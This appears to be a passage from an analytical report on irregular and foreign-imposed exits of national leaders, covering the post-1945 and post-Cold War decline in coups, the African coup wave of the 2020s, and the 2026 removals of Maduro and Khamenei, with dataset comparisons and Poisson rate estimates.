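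The claim that irregular exits became rarer after 1945 is hardest to defend when they are measured as a share of all exits. The rate per country-year offers some support, because it was probably higher before the war than after it. It averaged roughly 6 irregular exits per 100 country-years in 1875–1944 and about 3.4 in 1945–2015. But most of that difference comes from the years after 1990, and the average for 1945–1990 was 4.6.

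Forecasts of irregular exits depend heavily on the period used. At the 1991–2015 rate, a world of 190 states would have between three and four irregular exits a year, compared with almost nine at the 1875–2004 average. The recent rate seems the better starting point for a forecast about the present, but it covers only 25 years and excludes the coups of the 2020s. Coups also became common again after each earlier quiet period in the long record, including the one around 1900.

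## Why did coups become rarer after the Cold War, and have they returned?

Coups were once the most common way for a dictator to lose power. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extended Milan Svolik's data on how dictators left office, which ended in 2008, to 2012. Military coups caused about half of all exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 percent in the last decade of the data. Revolts, meaning exits due to mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots, rose from 4 percent of exits during the Cold War to 12 percent afterwards, and to one in four from 2010 to 2012.

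The share of exits due to coups fell by about 40 percentage points, while the share due to revolts rose by 8. Increases in other kinds of exit, such as elections, term limits, civil wars and deaths in office, must therefore have offset most of the fall in coups. The figure of one in four covers only three years, which included the Arab Spring.

The irregular share of exits also fell among leaders of all kinds. *Going, going, gone?* (Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, 2022) plots this share for each year using Archigos, and shows it dropping from about a third in the 1970s to a low of less than a tenth after the 1990s. That low is close to the 9 percent estimated above for 1991–2015.

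Researchers have linked the fall in coups to fewer military regimes, cuts in aid, the end of superpower sponsorship, more elections and higher incomes. They have tested the effect of aid most directly, but have mainly studied how it affects what coup leaders do once they hold power. For most of the other explanations, the evidence is that these conditions changed at about the time coups became rarer, though the rise in incomes does not fit that timing.

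### Fewer military regimes

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent by 2014. Officers in these regimes often replace one another by coup, much as a parliament removes a prime minister through a vote of no confidence. For example, coups toppled two of the three leaders of Argentina's 1966–1973 dictatorship.

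The decline of military regimes could explain much of the fall in coups, but probably not all of it. If coups were four times as frequent in military regimes as in other autocracies, a fall in the military share of autocracies from 38 to 10 percent would lower the coup rate among all autocracies by about 39 percent. If they were ten times as frequent, the rate would fall by about 57 percent. The share of dictators' exits caused by coups fell by more, about 80 percent, although a share and a rate are not strictly comparable.

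Rarer coups also lead to fewer military governments, since most military regimes begin with a coup. Goemans and Marinov (2008) report in *Putsch for Democracy* that in 1976, 42 countries had leaders who had come to power in a coup, and by 2004 only 21 did. The decline in military rule may thus have prolonged a fall in coups that began for other reasons. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz propose military rule's decline as a cause of rarer coups but do not test it.

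Military rule had not disappeared either. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) combined two datasets and found that, between 2000 and 2010, 21 of 150 countries had autocracies that at least one dataset labelled military.

### Aid and the pressure to hold elections

After the Cold War, Western governments began making aid conditional on elections. The European Union committed itself to this in 1991. Goemans and Marinov date the equivalent American law to 1997; it requires the president to suspend aid to a country after a coup. They argue that these conditions made coups less attractive, because successful plotters could no longer expect to keep power.

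Their model has two steps. A plotter first decides whether to attempt a coup and then, if it succeeds, whether to hold elections or try to stay in power. The plotter attempts the coup if

α × max(β, m) > s

where

- α is the chance that the coup succeeds
- β is the chance of holding on to power afterwards without elections, which is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails
- m is the value to the plotter of the policies that voters would choose
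- s is the value of leaving the present government in place

Suppose that α is 0.5 and s is 0.25. If β is 0.8, a coup is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is more than s, so the plotter attempts it and then stays in power. Now suppose that the threat of losing aid lowers β to 0.2. A plotter who dislikes what voters want (m = 0.3) would do best to hold elections after a coup, but the coup would then be worth only 0.15, which is less than s, so this plotter does nothing. A coup is still worth 0.35 to a plotter who shares the voters' views (m = 0.7), so that plotter attempts it and then holds elections. The pressure therefore reduces the number of coups and changes who attempts them.

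To test the argument, Goemans and Marinov combined Archigos with data on elections. They counted a takeover as a coup if domestic actors, including rebels, seized power by force or the threat of force. Competitive elections followed within five years in 20 percent of coups from 1960 to 1990 and in 68 percent of later ones. After the Cold War, countries that depended more on Western aid tended to hold elections sooner. Aid had no such effect before 1990, as one would expect if the conditions attached to aid mattered more than the money.

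The comparison covers 202 coups, of which 48 led to elections within five years. These totals match the two percentages only if fewer than 20 of the coups took place after 1990, so the 68 percent figure represents only about a dozen elections.

The test also concerns elections after coups more than the number of coups. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014), a summary of the version that Goemans and Marinov later published, reports a structural break after 1992, a lasting shift in the number of coups too large to be ordinary variation. This fits the theory, but anything else that changed in the early 1990s could also explain it. A stronger test would be to check whether coups declined most in the countries that depended most on aid.

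Critics also doubt that these elections were a sign of democracy. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog (2016), such arguments "have oversold the link between coups and democracy", partly because elections are a poor measure of democracy. Goemans and Marinov's figures give some support to both sides. Foreign observers judged 80 percent of the 42 post-coup elections they monitored after 1991 to be substantially free. But the coup leader was still in power after 35 percent of post-coup elections in that period, compared with 21 percent during the Cold War.

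Kendall-Taylor and Frantz are much less optimistic about coups, finding that democracy followed only 10 percent of successful coups against dictators, compared with 45 percent of revolts. The two results can both be right, because most of the coups they studied happened during the Cold War and a competitive election is an easier standard to meet than a transition to democracy.

Donors have not applied the rule consistently. The United States suspended military aid to Egypt after the army deposed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, then partly resumed it in April 2014. Plotters in other strategically important countries might reasonably expect similar treatment.

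### The end of superpower sponsorship

During the Cold War, the United States and the former colonial powers sometimes helped coup plotters, sometimes stopped them and sometimes did nothing. In 1962, President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. When his brother asked him to explain the difference, Kennedy joked that he could tell only after thinking about it for a while, according to Goemans and Marinov.

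Archigos lists foreign support for only 4 of 260 removals by the military. The loss of direct foreign help for plotters can therefore explain little of the decline in coups, unless much of that help stayed secret.

The Soviet collapse may have mattered more because it removed a source of money. Goemans points out that poor countries lost a major donor almost overnight, so a junta that refused Western demands for elections had no other donor to turn to. On this account, aid conditions worked because Western donors had few competitors. The timing fits, but the end of the Cold War changed both aid conditions and competition among donors, so their effects are hard to separate.

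### More elections and higher incomes

By the late 2000s, nine in ten countries held regular elections, and most of these elections were much more competitive than those before 1990. Elections give a leader's opponents another way to win power and can make a coup harder to justify. But Goemans and Marinov cite data in which coups account for three of every four breakdowns of democracy. Fewer coups would therefore let more democracies survive, even if elections did nothing to prevent coups.

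Elections can also provoke a takeover. Soldiers in Gabon deposed Ali Bongo in August 2023, just after he claimed victory in a presidential election, and soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power in November 2025, the day before the official election results were due. Elections spread at about the time coups became rarer, but it is unclear which caused the other.

Rising income is the weakest explanation for the fall in coups in the early 1990s. That richer countries have fewer coups is one of the more robust research findings, but the average income of countries outside the West fell slightly, from $2,474 in 1975 to $2,358 in 1995, in constant 1995 dollars. Growth therefore cannot have caused the decline, unless some coup-prone countries grew richer while the average did not. Later growth could still have helped keep coups rare in the 2000s.

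### Coups that look like resignations

Coups may have become rarer partly because soldiers changed how they remove leaders. If an open coup brings sanctions, plotters have a reason to make the leader resign instead.

Gleditsch and colleagues describe two such cases. When the Zimbabwean army took control in November 2017, a general denied on television that it was a military takeover. The officers wanted Robert Mugabe to resign voluntarily, offered him a safe retirement and threatened impeachment if he refused. In Algeria in 2019, after weeks of protest against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the army called for his removal under the constitutional article on presidents too ill to govern. He resigned the next day.

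A strict reader of the constitution could call both exits regular. But the leaders lost power because soldiers turned against them, so a dataset that relied on formal procedure would show fewer coups even if soldiers had lost no influence. This probably explains only a small part of the decline since the mid-1960s, because such cases would have to be very common to account for a fall that large.

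### Have coups returned since 2020?

Africa had 11 successful coups from 2020 to 2025, according to *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026), which uses Powell and Thyne's data. The Institute for Security Studies' *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa* also lists 11, by country. Myanmar's coup of February 2021 brings the world total to 12.

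| Year | Successful coups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali (August) | 1 |
| 2021 | Myanmar (February), Chad (April), Mali (May), Guinea (September), Sudan (October) | 5 |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) | 2 |
| 2023 | Niger (July), Gabon (August) | 2 |
| 2024 | None | 0 |
| 2025 | Madagascar (October), Guinea-Bissau (November) | 2 |
| 2026, to October | None | 0 |

The American capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026 is not in the table because a foreign state removed him.

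Some of the 12 are debatable. In Chad, rebels killed President Idriss Déby, and the army then installed his son instead of following the constitutional line of succession. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 11 in Africa only by including "palace coups". It calls the takeover in Guinea-Bissau a "ceremonial coup" because of a suspicion that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had agreed to his own removal to stop the election results from coming out. If he did, the event was more like a self-coup than a seizure of power from him.

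Twelve successful coups in six years is an average of two a year, about the rate of the 1990s and far below that of the 1960s.

| Period | Successful coups a year | Per 100 UN members a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 and 1966, the peak years | 12 | about 10 |
| 1990s | about 2 | about 1.1 |
| 2003–2010 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2011–2019 | about 0.9 | about 0.5 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The figure for the 1990s is a rough count of well-known takeovers, from Suriname in December 1990 to Côte d'Ivoire in December 1999. I calculated the figure for 2011–2019 from the total of 245 successful coups between 1950 and 2024 that Zhu takes from Powell and Thyne's data. Subtracting the 227 coups up to 2010 and the 10 from 2020 to 2024 leaves 8. For 1960 to 1990, Goemans and Marinov's totals imply about six coups a year, including takeovers by rebels, or three times the rate from 2020 to 2024.

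Coups roughly doubled in frequency after the 2010s, but from a very low level. The rate also varies greatly by region. Africa's 54 countries had 11 successful coups in 324 country-years, or 3.4 per 100, close to their 1950–2010 average of 3.6. The rest of the world had one in about 830 country-years, or 0.1 per 100, down from 2.0 in the earlier period.

Counting from 2020, when the wave began, gives the highest African rate. Africa had at least 13 successful coups from 2016 to 2025, including those that removed Mugabe in 2017 and Omar al-Bashir of Sudan in 2019. That is 2.4 per 100 country-years, still a third below the earlier average.

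Failed coups are harder to compare because lists differ in what they include. In December 2025, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reported five in Africa since 2020, the latest in Benin. If so, 11 of 16 attempts (69 percent) succeeded, close to the 67 percent for 2003–2010. Lists that include foiled plots and rebel attacks have more than three times as many failures, which would bring the success rate below half.

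The datasets change from year to year. Powell and Thyne warned in August 2026 that coming updates would lead to "substantial revisions". The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups since 1945, almost twice as many as Powell and Thyne list since 1950. It also lists 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

The two most recent major updates added 161 events to the Cline Center's list, but 113 of them came from re-examining cases in other datasets, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had rejected. In February 2026 the Center also corrected its entry for the takeover in Guinea-Bissau, which it had mistakenly marked as a conspiracy. A larger total in a newer version is therefore weak evidence that coups have become more common.

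### Why have the new juntas stayed in power?

Recent coup leaders have stayed in power much longer than earlier ones. Yekple and Mitkov cite a study in which the median coup leader from 2002 to 2020 gave up power after 22 days. None of the African coups from 2020 to 2025 had returned a country to civilian rule by March 2026. The leaders in Chad and Gabon held elections, but only to confirm themselves in office. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani became transitional president in 2025, for a term lasting until at least 2030.

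If the prospect of having to hold elections used to deter plotters, as Goemans and Marinov's theory holds, coups should become more common when juntas can avoid elections. In Africa after 2020, juntas avoided elections and coups became more common. Juntas may also have found other patrons. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reported that Russian forces intervened during a mutiny in Niger in August 2026. But these events do not amount to a test of the theory, because several other things changed in the same countries, including the strength of jihadist insurgencies.

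Elected leaders also lost public support by abusing their power. In Guinea, Alpha Condé changed the constitution to run for a third term in 2020, and special forces deposed him the following year. In Afrobarometer surveys of 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, two-thirds of respondents rejected military rule, but 54 percent said the army could legitimately take over if elected leaders abused their power. Yekple and Mitkov conclude that many people want soldiers to remove a bad leader and then give up power. Such attitudes make a coup easier to justify, though surveys cannot show how much they influenced the soldiers who carried out coups.

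The new military regimes may lead to more coups. Two of the 12 successful coups, in Mali in 2021 and Burkina Faso in September 2022, removed leaders who had come to power through coups less than a year earlier. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought Tchiani's forces for several hours in Niger's capital before the government regained control.

In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop. Officers seize power promising to defeat an insurgency, then fail, while junior soldiers keep dying at the front and have little say in how their commanders run the war. In 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. If Ben Hammou is right, the decline in military regimes that once helped make coups rarer has partly reversed in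 the Sahel.

### Leaders driven out by protest

Protests have also forced several leaders from office since 2024. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh fled to India in August 2024 after weeks of student-led demonstrations. K. P. Sharma Oli of Nepal resigned in September 2025, a day after police killed at least 19 protesters. Bulgaria's government resigned that December after mass demonstrations against its budget.

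Not all of these cases count as irregular exits. Gleditsch and colleagues note that Archigos does not classify the departures of Erich Honecker in East Germany in 1989 or Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia in 2000 as irregular, because both men formally resigned. By that standard, the Bulgarian exit is regular and the Nepalese one probably is too. Hasina's flight is more likely to count as irregular. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count revolts only against dictators, so their series would exclude any case in which the country was a democracy at the time.

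Counts of irregular exits understate the power of protest because they leave out leaders who resign when they see they are about to fall. This is one reason Gleditsch and colleagues studied all exits during mass dissent, not only irregular ones. In data from 1945 to 2006, large nonviolent campaigns threatened leaders more than violent ones did. Ne Win of Burma, for example, survived many armed rebellions on the country's borders, then resigned during a largely nonviolent uprising in 1988.

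### Was Madagascar in 2025 a coup or a revolt?

The fall of President Andry Rajoelina in October 2025 involved a protest movement, a mutiny and an impeachment within three weeks. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a policy paper from the United Nations Development Programme, gives the sequence:

- **25 September:** Youth-led protests broke out over water and electricity cuts. The government imposed curfews the next day and dissolved the cabinet three days after that.
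- **11 October:** Soldiers from CAPSAT, an army personnel and logistics unit, sided with the protesters. Rajoelina left the country.
- **The following days:** The National Assembly moved to impeach Rajoelina, and the constitutional court declared that the presidency was vacant.
- **14 October:** CAPSAT announced that it was taking control of the state.
- **17 October:** Its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took the oath as interim president.

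The new authorities have cited the impeachment and the court's ruling to argue that the transfer of power was legal. The African Union disagreed and suspended Madagascar on 15 October. Researchers could record this event in several ways.

| Way of counting | What Madagascar adds |
|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne: soldiers or officials illegally unseat the leader and hold power for seven days | A successful coup |
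| Kendall-Taylor and Frantz: mass protest ends a dictator's rule | A revolt, if Rajoelina counts as a dictator |
| Archigos, if the mutiny and protests were decisive | An irregular exit, attributed to the military or to popular protest |
| Archigos, if the impeachment and court ruling were decisive | A regular exit |

Rajoelina's exit seems best described as irregular, because he had lost the soldiers' support and fled before the Assembly acted. It is harder to say whether the army or the crowds forced him out. The soldiers might never have mutinied without the protests, but the protests had gone on for more than two weeks without removing him.

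The military first installed Rajoelina as president in 2009, after forcing out his predecessor. He left office after the 2013 election, in which he did not stand, and returned by winning the 2018 election. He therefore has two leader spells, and only the first began irregularly. A forecaster who looked only at how he entered office the second time would have missed the earlier irregular entry.

Classifying the fall of Madagascar's leader as a revolt instead of a coup would lower the world's count of successful coups from 2020 to 2025 from 12 to 11, which hardly changes the rate. It would change the revolt rate more, because revolts are much rarer. A forecaster who added a coup rate from one dataset to a revolt rate from another could count Madagascar twice.

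## Did foreign-imposed exits become rarer after 1945?

Foreign-imposed exits became much rarer after 1945, falling far more steeply than irregular exits. Foreign states directly removed about 1.5 leaders per 100 country-years from 1875 to 1945, and about 0.15 from 1946 to 2004. Covert action probably explains less than half of this fall, because Archigos counts foreign-sponsored coups as irregular exits. Foreign forces removed the leaders of Venezuela and Iran within two months in early 2026, but two cases are too few to show whether the older rate has returned.

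### Two counts of foreign removals

In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) set out to list every case in the past two centuries in which one state overthrew the government of another. The list has 120 cases from 1816 to 2008, as the political scientist James Lee Ray notes in a review. Archigos lists 72 leaders deposed by another state between 1875 and 2004.

Much of the gap arises because Downes starts 59 years earlier than Archigos and stops four years later. If the 120 cases were spread evenly, about 81 would fall in the Archigos years, which is not far from 72. They were not spread evenly, so the match may be partly coincidence.

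The two lists also treat sponsored coups differently. Scholars of regime change often include coups that a foreign government organised. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* lists the overthrows of Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala in 1954 and Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973 alongside invasions. Downes includes some of these coups but cannot be counting every removal in which a foreign state was involved, because that rule would give about 121 cases in Archigos from 1875 to 2004 alone, and Downes's 120 must also cover 1816 to 1874. The antiwar writer David Swanson (2022), in *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, calls Downes's list "super-selective" and complains that it omits the fall of Ukraine's government in 2014, which Swanson considers an American-backed coup.

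The lists also count slightly different things. Ray describes three types of case in Downes's data: the intervener removes only the leader, removes the leader and builds new institutions, or restores an earlier regime. A restoration can end an occupation government without deposing any leader whom Archigos would list. Annexation removes a leader without creating a new national regime, so it fits Archigos better than a list of regime changes. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, for example, lost their leaders this way when the Soviet Union absorbed them in 1940.

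### When and where did foreign states remove leaders?

By Swanson's tally, four small Central American countries were the targets in 20 of the 120 cases on Downes's list: Honduras in eight (more than any other country), Nicaragua in five, Guatemala in four and El Salvador in three. They were often the interveners as well. Guatemala took part in eight overthrows and El Salvador in five, compared with 11 for France. Most of these episodes date from the nineteenth century and the first years of the twentieth, when presidents in the region routinely backed exiles from neighbouring countries or sent their own armies across the border. In 1907, for example, Nicaraguan troops helped to drive out Manuel Bonilla of Honduras.

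The great powers intervened even more often. The United States took part in 33 overthrows, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, and Prussia or Germany in 14. The interveners add up to 153, more than the number of overthrows, because states sometimes acted together. Belgium and Hungary were each targeted four times, mostly because of the world wars.

Archigos can be used to estimate the rate of foreign-imposed exits. Of the 72 foreign removals that Goemans and colleagues list, 45 to 50 came after 1918 and the other 22 to 27 came earlier. The published totals do not separate the years before and after 1945, but the clear cases between 1946 and 2004 are few enough to list from general histories.

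| Year | Leader | Foreign state responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Imre Nagy, Hungary | Soviet Union |
| 1979 | Pol Pot, Cambodia | Vietnam |
| 1979 | Idi Amin, Uganda | Tanzania |
| 1979 | Jean-Bédel Bokassa, Central African Republic | France |
| 1979 | Hafizullah Amin, Afghanistan | Soviet Union |
| 1983 | Hudson Austin, Grenada | United States, with Caribbean allies |
| 1989 | Manuel Noriega, Panama | United States |
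| 1994 | Raoul Cédras, Haiti | United States, by threat of invasion |
| 1998 | Johnny Paul Koroma, Sierra Leone | Nigeria, leading a West African force |
| 2001 | Mohammed Omar, Afghanistan | United States, with Afghan allies |
| 2003 | Saddam Hussein, Iraq | United States, with allies |

Four other cases are arguable. Alexander Dubček lost the leadership of Czechoslovakia eight months after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. Duong Van Minh surrendered South Vietnam to the North in 1975, and his state disappeared. In 1990 Syrian forces drove out Michel Aoun, who headed one of two rival governments in Lebanon. The emir of Kuwait fled an Iraqi invasion the same year but returned the next. The total for 1946 to 2004 is therefore between 11 and 15, and the rest of the 45 to 50 exits fall between 1919 and 1945.

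| Period | Foreign-imposed exits | Country-years (estimate) | Per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1875–1918 | 22–27 | 2,200 | 1.0–1.2 |
| 1919–1945 | 30–39 | 1,750 | 1.7–2.2 |
| 1946–2004 | 11–15 | 8,750 | 0.13–0.17 |

The rate after 1945 is about a tenth of the rate before. Archigos may code a few of the listed cases differently, and the list may miss some in obscure places. But even if the list missed half the postwar cases and the true number was 30, the rate would still have fallen by two-thirds, from about 1.1 to 0.34.

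Foreign states removed about eight leaders a decade before 1946 and about two a decade afterwards, although there were by then more than twice as many leaders. The growth in the number of states therefore does not explain the decline either. Foreign-imposed exits also fell as a share of all exits, from between 2.5 and 4 percent before 1919 to about 1 percent after 1945. The number and the share do not agree in this way for irregular exits, whose share of all exits stayed high until the 1990s.

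### Did foreign states stop intervening, or just stop deposing leaders?

A broader series shows a less dramatic change. The political scientist John Owen listed cases in which one state used force or other pressure to impose or uphold political institutions in another, and later work added some covert operations, including those in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973. With each target counted at most once a year, the extended list has 16 targets in 1944 and 1945 alone, when the Allied and Soviet armies crossed Europe and occupied Japan and Korea. It has another 36 from 1946 to 1999.

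These 36 are spread fairly evenly, with two in the late 1940s, seven in the 1950s, ten in the 1960s, eight in the 1970s, four in the 1980s and five in the 1990s. They occurred at a rate of about 0.46 per 100 country-years, roughly three times the postwar rate of foreign-imposed exits, so foreign powers continued to fight over how other countries were governed.

After 1945, foreign states still intervened in other countries but deposed their leaders less often. In South Vietnam, American, Australian, South Korean and other troops fought to keep a government in place. Iran and Iraq each appear as the other's target in 1980, at the start of a war in which neither side toppled the other's leader. In Chile and Guatemala, local soldiers removed the leader. Counting all foreign interference would therefore show a much smaller change at 1945 than counting only deposed leaders.

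### Why did direct removals become rare?

The most obvious explanation is that the great powers stopped fighting one another. Germany and the Soviet Union overran much of Europe between 1939 and 1945, and the victors then removed the governments that Germany and its allies had installed. Without a third world war, there was no similar wave of removals. The timing fits well, and great-power war probably accounts for most of the exceptionally high rate between 1919 and 1945.

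War between the great powers does less to explain why there were also so many foreign removals before 1914, when Europe's great powers were mostly at peace with one another. Honduras and its neighbours, for example, overthrew each other's presidents in this period. If ten of the 22 to 27 removals before 1919 happened during the First World War, the remaining 12 to 17 would give a rate of 0.6 to 0.9 per 100 country-years for 1875 to 1913, at least three and a half times the post-1945 rate.

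A second possible explanation is the norm against conquest. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another state's territory or political independence, and states have seldom annexed a whole country since. Conquest had often caused foreign-imposed exits before then. Italy took Ethiopia in 1936 and Albania in 1939, and the Soviet Union took the Baltic states in 1940. None of the 11 clear postwar cases ended in annexation. Among the arguable cases, South Vietnam became part of a unified Vietnam, and Iraq annexed Kuwait, but a military coalition reversed the annexation within seven months.

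However, the rule alone has not been enough to prevent foreign-imposed exits. More than 60 states had renounced war as an instrument of policy under the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the worst wave of removals followed within about a decade. The Charter also forbids much more than annexation, yet the Soviet Union, the United States, Vietnam, Tanzania and France have all removed foreign leaders since it took effect. The rule seems to have done more to prevent annexation than to protect individual rulers.

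Nuclear deterrence fits the evidence less well. The table has no clear case between 1946 and 1955, but for the first four of those years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet arsenal was small for some time afterwards. Nuclear weapons also protect the states that have them, and perhaps close allies. None of the deposed leaders in the table had any, and Honduras and Nicaragua would not have had them in 1907 even if they had existed. Deterrence may still matter indirectly, by helping to prevent another great-power war, but that is already part of the first explanation.

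### How much is due to covert action?

The remaining explanation is partly about how exits are classified. During the Cold War, an American or Soviet invasion risked a confrontation with the other superpower and embarrassed a government that claimed to respect the UN Charter. Funding a general or a rebel group was cheaper and easier to deny. If foreign states merely switched methods, they continued to remove leaders, but those exits were counted as irregular rather than foreign-imposed.

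By a rough estimate, covert action accounts for at most about two-fifths of the postwar fall in foreign-imposed exits. Chiozza and Goemans's wider definition, which counts any foreign support, adds 49 foreign removals since 1919. If all 49 happened after 1945, a generous assumption, the postwar total would rise from between 11 and 15 to between 60 and 64, and the rate from about 0.15 to 0.7 per 100 country-years. That is still only half the rate before 1946, even though this calculation adds no sponsored coups to the earlier period.

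Undiscovered secret operations could raise the figure. But the fall would disappear only if foreign states were behind about a third of the roughly 340 irregular exits between 1945 and 2004. The data surely miss some cases of foreign involvement, but a third seems too many, since soldiers can usually seize power without outside help.

If fear of the other superpower was the main reason for secrecy, direct removals should have become more common after the Soviet Union collapsed. There were seven clear cases from 1946 to 1990 (0.11 per 100 country-years) and four from 1991 to 2004 (0.16). The rate rose, as predicted, but the counts are so small that one fewer removal in the later period would nearly eliminate the increase.

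Some later exits also fall close to the boundary between irregular and foreign-imposed. Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi of Libya in 2011 after months of NATO air strikes. His exit is irregular under the Archigos rules because Libyans removed him. The exit of Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia is harder to classify. He refused to accept an election defeat and left in January 2017, after West African troops had entered the country. His exit could count as foreign-imposed through the threat of force, although voters had already rejected him.

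### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) called it the most assertive American action to achieve regime change since the invasion of Iraq. Maduro's exit is easy to classify as foreign-imposed because the Archigos codebook lists kidnapping as one way a state can remove a foreign leader. He was taken to New York for trial, where prosecutors added charges in October over the alleged torture of American detainees (International Business Times, *Maduro And His Wife Face Torture Charges*, 2026).

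His successor's entry is harder to classify. Venezuela's high court named the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as interim president. President Trump announced that the United States would "run" the country and indicated that she would act as a partner, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Goemans and colleagues do not count foreign support for a particular leader as imposition, so Rodríguez's entry is probably regular, like that of Kennedy's vice-president. Venezuela would then count as a foreign-imposed exit but not as a foreign-imposed entry.

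Eight weeks later, on 28 February, an air strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader for 36 years. The Israeli military said its forces had killed him. Michigan Public's *Iran's Ayatollah Ali Khamenei is killed in Israeli strike* (2026) describes American support for the attacks, and South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) calls the killing a joint operation. Iran's elected president, Masoud Pezeshkian, survived, but Khamenei was the effective leader in the Archigos sense because, as Fortune noted, he had the final say on all major policies.

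His exit should count as foreign-imposed because another state's military removed him directly, with an air strike. Goemans and colleagues class assassinations as irregular exits, but they have domestic opponents in mind. A coder who applied the assassination rule mechanically would classify his exit as irregular.

The succession is harder to record. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week after the strike, but his whereabouts were still unknown in July, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions, and that it was unclear how much power Mojtaba had. Archigos coders would have to pick one person as the leader. Mojtaba still held the title on 2 December, when *Why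 Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026) described efforts to establish his standing as a cleric. Oghbai was writing for an exiled opposition group, which has no obvious motive to exaggerate Mojtaba's position.

In August 2025, an Israeli strike in Yemen killed Ahmed al-Rahawi, prime minister in the Houthi government, which controls the capital. This third killing does not belong in the count because the Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, held the real power, and most states recognise a rival government.

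The regimes in Venezuela and Iran both survived the loss of their leaders. Trump and Israeli leaders had called for the overthrow of Iran's system, but Khamenei's son succeeded him. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) considered it an open question whether Maduro's removal would return Venezuela to democracy. Maduro's capture could count in Downes's data as a removal limited to the leader. Khamenei's death is harder to classify because the attackers did not get a friendlier government in Tehran, or at least not one they had chosen.

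Downes found that removals limited to the leader are especially likely to end badly. An imposed ruler has to satisfy both the foreign sponsor and people at home, who usually want different things, and this raises the risk of a violent overthrow. The risk is greater if the army breaks up, since its soldiers may take their weapons and start an insurgency. So foreign-imposed exits can cause later irregular ones. Rodríguez is more exposed to competing foreign and domestic demands than Mojtaba Khamenei, who owes Washington nothing.

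### What can two events show about the rate?

The two removals are weak evidence that the frequency of foreign-imposed exits has changed, because the Poisson interval around a count of two is wide. They may still turn out to be "a new paradigm in international relations", as the South China Morning Post's article presents them.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing 0, 1, 2 or more events when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly k events is

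P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. A 95 percent interval for μ leaves out the values that would make the observed count surprising. For two events, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2. If μ were 0.24, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of two or more events, and if it were 7.2, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of two or fewer. Dividing both limits by the country-years observed turns them into rates.

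| Period and cases | Removals | Country-years | Per 100 country-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026, Maduro and Khamenei | 2 | 380 | 0.53 | 0.06–1.9 |
| 2025–2026, Maduro only | 1 | 380 | 0.26 | 0.01–1.5 |
| 2005–2026, Maduro and Khamenei | 2 | 4,180 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.17 |

The interval in the first row includes both the postwar rate of about 0.15 and the pre-1946 rate of 1.5, so two removals in two years are compatible with either no change from the postwar rate or a full return to the earlier one. A coder might call Khamenei's death an irregular exit, and excluding it halves the estimate but leaves the range almost as wide.

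Counting from 2005 instead of 2025 gives a rate ten times lower from the same two events. The earlier start is fairer, because choosing 2025 means picking the period after seeing what happened in it. Two events in 22 years are too few for the old rate to have held over the whole period, although the count cannot rule out a sudden rise in 2026. Adding Jammeh as a third case would not change this.

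The same method shows that the fall after 1945 was not due to chance. Even with all four arguable cases assigned to the postwar years, the interval for 1946 to 2004 is 0.1 to 0.3 per 100 country-years, well below the interval for 1875 to 1945, which is 1.1 to 1.9.

At the postwar rate, a world of 190 states would average about 0.29 foreign removals a year and have two or more in a single year about once in three decades. This understates how often such years occur, because the Poisson formula assumes that one removal has no bearing on the next. Foreign forces removed four leaders in 1979, and if removals were independent, the chance of four or more that year would have been about one in 10,000. The two removals in 2026 were hardly independent either, since the same American administration was involved in both. The true intervals must therefore be wider than those in the table.

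A better test would count only future removals. If the postwar rate still holds, we would expect foreign states to depose about three leaders in the ten years from 2027. Under the simple Poisson assumption, the chance of seven or more would be about 3 percent, so that many would be reasonable evidence that the rate had risen.

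## How do exits differ between democracies and dictatorships?

Dictators are far more likely than other leaders to lose power irregularly. Between 1946 and 2008, about half of dictators' exits were irregular, compared with roughly a tenth of other leaders' exits. Nearly all the leaders whom foreign states removed in those years were also dictators.

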